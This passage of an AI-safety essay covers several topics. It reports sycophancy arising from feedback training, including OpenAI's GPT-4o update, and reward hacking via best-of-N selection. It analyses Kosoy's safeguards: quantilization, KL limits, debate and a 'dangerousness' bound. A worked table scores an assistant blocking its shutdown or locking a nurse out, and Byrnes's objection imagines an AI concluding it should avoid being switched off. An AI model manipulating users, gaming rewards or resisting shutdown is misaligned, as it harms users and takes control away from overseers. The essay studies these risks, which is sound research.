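No real people took part, and the researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable. The experiment shows what training can do with vulnerable users, but not how common such users are. The result also held for larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. An assistant that has worked with one nurse for a year could learn tricks specific to that person.

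OpenAI saw a milder version of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Because several changes came at once, we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

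Some expert testers felt the new model was slightly off, but its test scores were good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of those results and began to withdraw it three days later. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy, and the trial with users was a poor check because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem.

Even without further training, a system can exploit a faulty measure by generating many outputs and picking the one with the highest score. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies outputs picked this way that pass a learned safety check but violate the real requirement. The risk depends on how often the system generates such outputs and how highly they score.

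### Sampling from the better questions

Kosoy's first concern about dialogic reinforcement learning is that a question can itself be an attack. An AI that searches a vast number of annotated questions for the best one may find one that manipulates the user. The proposed safeguard is *quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor devised at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* D, ranks the options by expected usefulness, and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests a base distribution that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it.

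No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution:

$$Q(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Suppose one question in a million is harmful, and the AI picks at random from the top-ranked thousandth of questions. The probability of a harmful question is then at most 0.000001/0.001, or one in a thousand. It reaches that limit only if every harmful question ranks in the top thousandth. An AI that always asked the top-ranked question might ask a harmful one every time.

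The limit applies to a single question. If each of 1,000 questions independently has a one in a thousand chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful question is 63%. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they make repeated decisions.

Quantilization can be both safe and useful only if useful questions are much easier to find than harmful ones, which Kosoy states as the key assumption. The table shows the highest possible risk when the AI sets q to the share of useful questions, so that it samples mostly useful ones.

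| Useful questions | Harmful questions | Highest risk per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |

The assumption seems plausible for questions that would completely change a sensible adult's values, because such questions may be extremely rare or not exist. It is much less plausible for questions that influence people mildly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing only the order of questions changed the values people reported. In the experiments of Williams and colleagues, harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training, even though the initial model almost always behaved well and training found new behaviour only by random sampling.

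Repeated selection may help explain this. If a system keeps the best tenth of its outputs, learns to produce outputs like those, and does this three times, an output can become 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start. A designer would therefore have to limit the total selection across all rounds.

Kosoy's Hippocratic scheme applies a similar calculation to actions. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* gives an example in which a user believes their work has at most a 1% chance of leading to disaster in the next hour. The AI draws five plans from its model of what the user might do and picks the most promising, so the risk is at most 5%. It takes over from the user only if the expected benefit outweighs the extra risk.

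Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers options with effects that the score leaves out. If the hidden harm can be unlimited but the hidden benefit can't, no strategy has a better guarantee than quantilization. If both can be unlimited, only copying the base distribution is safe. *When to use quantilization* explains that subtracting a penalty for unusual actions from the score isn't enough, because the agent may still settle on one action, and that action could do unlimited hidden harm.

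Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. On all three tasks, they did better than agents that maximised the reward, but the best quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation on only one. On the other two, including the only task where the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. A related method for robots, which chooses randomly among high-scoring actions instead of always taking the best, helped only modestly in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

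### When the base distribution is a prediction

Nobody has a list of the questions a trustworthy person might ask, so the base distribution would probably be a model that predicts them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to such a model can be a weak safeguard. The paper measures closeness by *KL divergence*, the average evidence an agent's actions give that they came from the agent rather than the model. Developers often use a KL limit or penalty when they train language models with reinforcement learning.

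A careful predictor can't rule out much in a new situation, so it has to give some probability to actions that the person would never take, especially simple ones. An agent that seeks reward can then pick out those actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that after any unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying fairly close to an idealised Bayesian predictor. The policy's distance from the predictor is small if the event and the reward function have short descriptions. More training data barely helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

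In one experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half a point. With a total KL limit of 20 *nats*, a unit of evidence, the teacher learned to say nothing. Most of its divergence from the base model came from the first few silences. After that, the base model itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added little divergence. Even a limit of 10 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1, led to many empty messages. The result isn't dangerous, but it supports the claim that reinforcement learning can amplify simple behaviour that real teachers would avoid.

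The theorem's weakness for KL limits also applies to quantilization. A quantilizer that samples from the top thousandth has a KL divergence of at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from its base distribution, but over three questions sampled separately the total can exceed 20 nats. The guarantee is also relative to the predictor's distribution. Suppose nurses never ask manipulative questions, but in the first week of an epidemic a model of nurses gives such questions a probability of 1 in 10,000. Sampling from the model's top thousandth can raise that to 10%, while sampling from the questions nurses really ask would leave it at zero. A fixed question generator with a known share of harmful questions would avoid the problem, but someone would have to establish that share.

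Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person assigns to it. With high probability, this is never more than the person's own probability of taking that action. When the models disagree, these lowest probabilities sum to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. These requests become rare over time, but nobody yet knows how to compute such a predictor efficiently. In dialogic reinforcement learning, a request for help would itself be a question to the user, so it would need a fixed wording that is known to be safe.

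### Arguing against the annotation

Kosoy's safeguard against convincing but inaccurate annotations is a form of debate in which the AI writes a second text that tries to refute the annotation. For the assistant's first attempt to ask about c, the second text might read, "The formal question is about vials that expire in a year. The explanation doesn't mention expiry, and you may be picturing doses that expire tomorrow."

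This helps only if valid objections are more convincing than invalid ones. In an earlier example, 80% of annotations were accurate, and the nurse accepted 90% of the accurate ones and 60% of the inaccurate ones, so 86% of accepted annotations were accurate. If the objections reduce these acceptance rates to 80% and 20%, 94% of accepted annotations are accurate. But if they halve both rates, to 45% and 30%, the share stays at 86% and the nurse has to read twice as many annotations to accept the same number.

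Kosoy suggests that one might justify debate by treating each argument as a piece of evidence. A one-sided annotation is then like a selective report, and the objection supplies some of what it left out. But the same AI writes both, so the objection has to be a real attempt to refute the annotation.

### One player for every moment

These safeguards are meant to stop the AI from changing the user's mind in harmful ways. Users also change their minds on their own, not always in response to evidence. The subjective regret bound assumes that the user has one set of beliefs and values, so Kosoy proposes a different definition of regret for fickle users.

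The idea is to treat the interaction as a game with many players. Every possible history h of actions and observations has its own player, who chooses the AI's next action and judges the outcome by the user's beliefs and reward function at that moment. In an *equilibrium*, no player could do better by choosing differently, given what the others will do. Let V_h be the value that player h expects in equilibrium, and let Q_h(a) be the value if the AI takes action a now and the later players keep to the equilibrium. The difference is called a *Bellman error*. Ignoring discounting, the regret is the sum of these errors over the histories that actually occur:

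$$\text{regret}=\sum_{t}\left[V_{h_t}-Q_{h_t}(a_t)\right]$$

Suppose the nurse's c is 5 on Monday and 0.1 on Tuesday, and each day there is a new box with a 31% chance of having frozen. If the assistant tests a vial on both days, it makes the right choice on Monday but loses 0.4 points on Tuesday, so its regret is 0.4. Judging both days by Monday's values would give a regret of 0. If the user simply updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the new definition agrees with the subjective regret bound.

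In the model, learning one's values is different from having them changed. A player can be unsure of their own reward function, and later players can have a different one. Suppose Monday's nurse thinks their c is equally likely to be 0.1 or 5, and could find out which by talking to a family whose child received a useless dose. As calculated earlier, knowing c is worth 0.2 points for such a box, so the assistant should encourage the conversation if having it loses fewer points than that.

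Now suppose Monday's nurse has a c of 5, and constant alerts would wear them down until their c is 0.1. The nurse would then want the next box given out, but Monday's nurse values that at −8.5 and a test at 6.2. The assistant should avoid causing that change. In Kosoy's terms, the change is illegitimate because it gives the nurse a different reward function, whereas better beliefs about the reward function would be a legitimate change.

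In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. Either nurse might say on Tuesday, "I've thought about it, and I worry less about useless doses now." The assistant has to decide from its model of the nurse whether they have discovered something or just become tired. Blair and colleagues' dialogues about respect suggest that some changes may be neither, because the user may have had no settled view to discover.

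### Doing no worse than the baseline

Kosoy also points out that this regret bound guarantees nothing if the user's beliefs are too complex for the AI to model accurately. An AI could then be powerful enough to do catastrophic damage without understanding the user well enough to avoid it. Kosoy therefore adds a condition that should hold even when the AI can't learn to do well.

The condition compares the AI with its baseline policy. Let S be an event that the AI can observe, such as the arrival of a better system. One policy follows the baseline until S, and the other follows the AI's learning algorithm until S. Both then switch to the best policy by the user's beliefs. The *dangerousness* of the algorithm is the difference in expected utility U:

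$$\text{dangerousness}_S=\mathbb E\left[U(\pi_{\text{baseline}\to S})\right]-\mathbb E\left[U(\pi_{\text{learn}\to S})\right]$$

If this difference is zero or negative, the user expects to be no worse off with the AI than without it. For users who change their minds, Kosoy replaces the difference with a sum of Bellman errors that uses their beliefs and preferences at each moment.

To see what the condition rules out, suppose the nurse thinks the assistant is faulty and tries to switch it off. The nurse believes the clinic earns 10 points a week with the assistant off and 4 with it on. S is the arrival of a repaired version in ten weeks. The clinic will then earn 12 points a week for another 40 weeks, unless the old assistant has done permanent damage. In the baseline, the assistant complies.

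| Response to the shutdown | Points before S | Points after S | Dangerousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 100 | 480 | 0 |
| Block the switch for one week, then comply | 94 | 480 | 6 |
| Block the switch until S | 40 | 480 | 60 |
| Permanently lock the nurse out of the ordering system | 40 | 160 | 380 |

A limit of 10 would allow at most a short delay. The last two rows differ only in what happens after S. Without that part of the definition, an AI could avoid harm now while destroying opportunities that a better AI could have used.

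Kosoy argues that an AI could keep its dangerousness low without a good prior over the user's beliefs, which can be represented as a list of answers to questions. If the AI samples questions at random from a fixed distribution and checks its predictions of the user's answers, it learns how accurate it is on questions from that distribution. For example, if it predicts 300 answers correctly in a row, it can be 95% confident that it would be wrong less than 1% of the time. It could take only actions that this evidence shows to be safe, and otherwise follow the baseline. If the user's answers depend on the order of the questions, there is no single list to learn, but Kosoy thinks that learning any of the equally plausible interpretations would be good enough.

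This would also allow developers to use learning methods that nobody fully understands. The AI could attach a formal proof of safety to each action, and a simple program could check the proof.

Kosoy then gives a strong counterargument. If users need debate to answer reliably, the answer that matters is the one they would give after hearing the best objections. The AI can test whether the nurse accepts an annotation, and whether they still accept it after a hundred objections, but it can't establish by testing that no further objection would change their mind. So if debate is necessary, it may be impossible to guarantee the limit on dangerousness in the worst case. A weaker guarantee might remain, for example about objections that people raise, but it would not cover an objection that only the AI could think of.

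### A hypothesis that favours shutdown

Another variant builds a reason to shut down into the AI's prior. The prior gives a small probability to "universe W", in which all of the AI's other assumptions are wrong and shutting down is far better than anything else. The AI also assumes that the user understands the formal question "W?" perfectly, without an annotation. It shuts down whenever it thinks the user would be likely enough to answer yes at some future time when the user's answers are still reliable.

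If the assistant can predict that its strange stock orders would lead the nurse to conclude next week that something is badly wrong, it will shut down today. Kosoy also wants futures with unreliable answers to favour shutdown, so that the AI can't avoid shutting down by deciding that most futures are corrupt. Evidence against the AI's assumptions also counts in favour of W. If W starts with a probability of 0.1%, seeing a pattern that is 100 times as likely in W as otherwise raises that probability to about 9%.

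This doesn't help if the user realises that something is wrong only after a catastrophe. It would be safer for the AI to undo everything it had done before shutting down, but Kosoy notes that "undo" is hard to specify. A discarded vial can't be restored, and the clinic may now rely on an order that the assistant placed last month. Kosoy presents universe W as a way to harden a system that is already close to safe.

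### Can a regret bound rule out bad goals?

All of these definitions judge an AI by its results. Byrnes objects that proving good results may be impossible without first solving the problem of AI systems that develop their own goals. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, he traces this problem to how an AI would come to understand the world well enough to get good results.

Byrnes thinks updating probabilities on a list of hypotheses won't be enough to reach human-level understanding, because someone has to come up with the hypotheses. An AI helping to invent a microscope might see a connection between lenses and an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, and set itself the temporary goal of studying that branch. To do this well, it would have to plan and learn which of its own thoughts are productive. But an AI that plans its learning might work out that it would learn more if nobody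 could switch it off. It could act on that conclusion before it had made any of the accurate predictions that the regret bound is about.

Kosoy agrees that an advanced AI has to learn how to think, and replies that the framework of metacognitive agents is an attempt to formalise this. The theory also covers unwanted goals, which appear in a Bayesian agent as malign hypotheses that might predict well for a while to gain influence over what the agent does. Kosoy also denies assuming any particular kind of algorithm, since any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm should have regret that shrinks to zero relative to some natural prior.

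These replies show where the theory would have to address the problem, but they don't yet solve it. The analysis of metacognitive agents is unfinished. A bound relative to some natural prior helps the nurse only if that prior includes a good enough model of the nurse. The bound also covers only the AI's intended outputs, so it wouldn't stop a program from exploiting a flaw in the computer it runs on. Kosoy has suggested preventing this by running the AI under a form of encryption, which would work in principle but make the computation extremely slow.

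Byrnes doesn't claim such proofs are impossible, but he expects that any successful proof for a very capable system would have to discuss unwanted goals at length. Kosoy hopes to exclude such goals with more general assumptions. A regret bound for a learner that chooses its own lines of thought would be the clearest evidence for Kosoy's view.

### How much time there would be

Even a sound protocol would have to be ready before someone builds an unsafe AI that can overpower everyone else. A dialogic AI has to predict its user's answers, so it needs to imitate a person at least briefly. Other proposals need much more imitation, because they rely on an AI that reproduces long stretches of human thinking at high speed. Kosoy describes three possible worlds, depending on how hard it is to gain overwhelming power compared with imitating people:

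- World A: an AI can gain such power before it can imitate a person even briefly. This would be a problem for dialogic reinforcement learning, though Kosoy isn't sure it would be fatal.
- World B: an AI needs to be capable of brief imitation to gain such power, but not of long, fast imitation. Dialogic reinforcement learning could be ready in time, while proposals that rely on long imitation probably could not.
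- World C: an AI can't gain such power until it can imitate people accurately for long periods. Both approaches could work. A dialogic AI would still be at a disadvantage against an unsafe one because it takes fewer risks, but Kosoy expects it to build defences faster than an AI that imitates people.

Many experiments in this field show that language models can already simulate a user in a short conversation, and no AI has gained overwhelming power. World A therefore seems less likely than it did when Kosoy described it. But a dialogic AI would have to predict how one particular nurse would answer a question nobody has asked before, which is considerably harder than sounding like a nurse.
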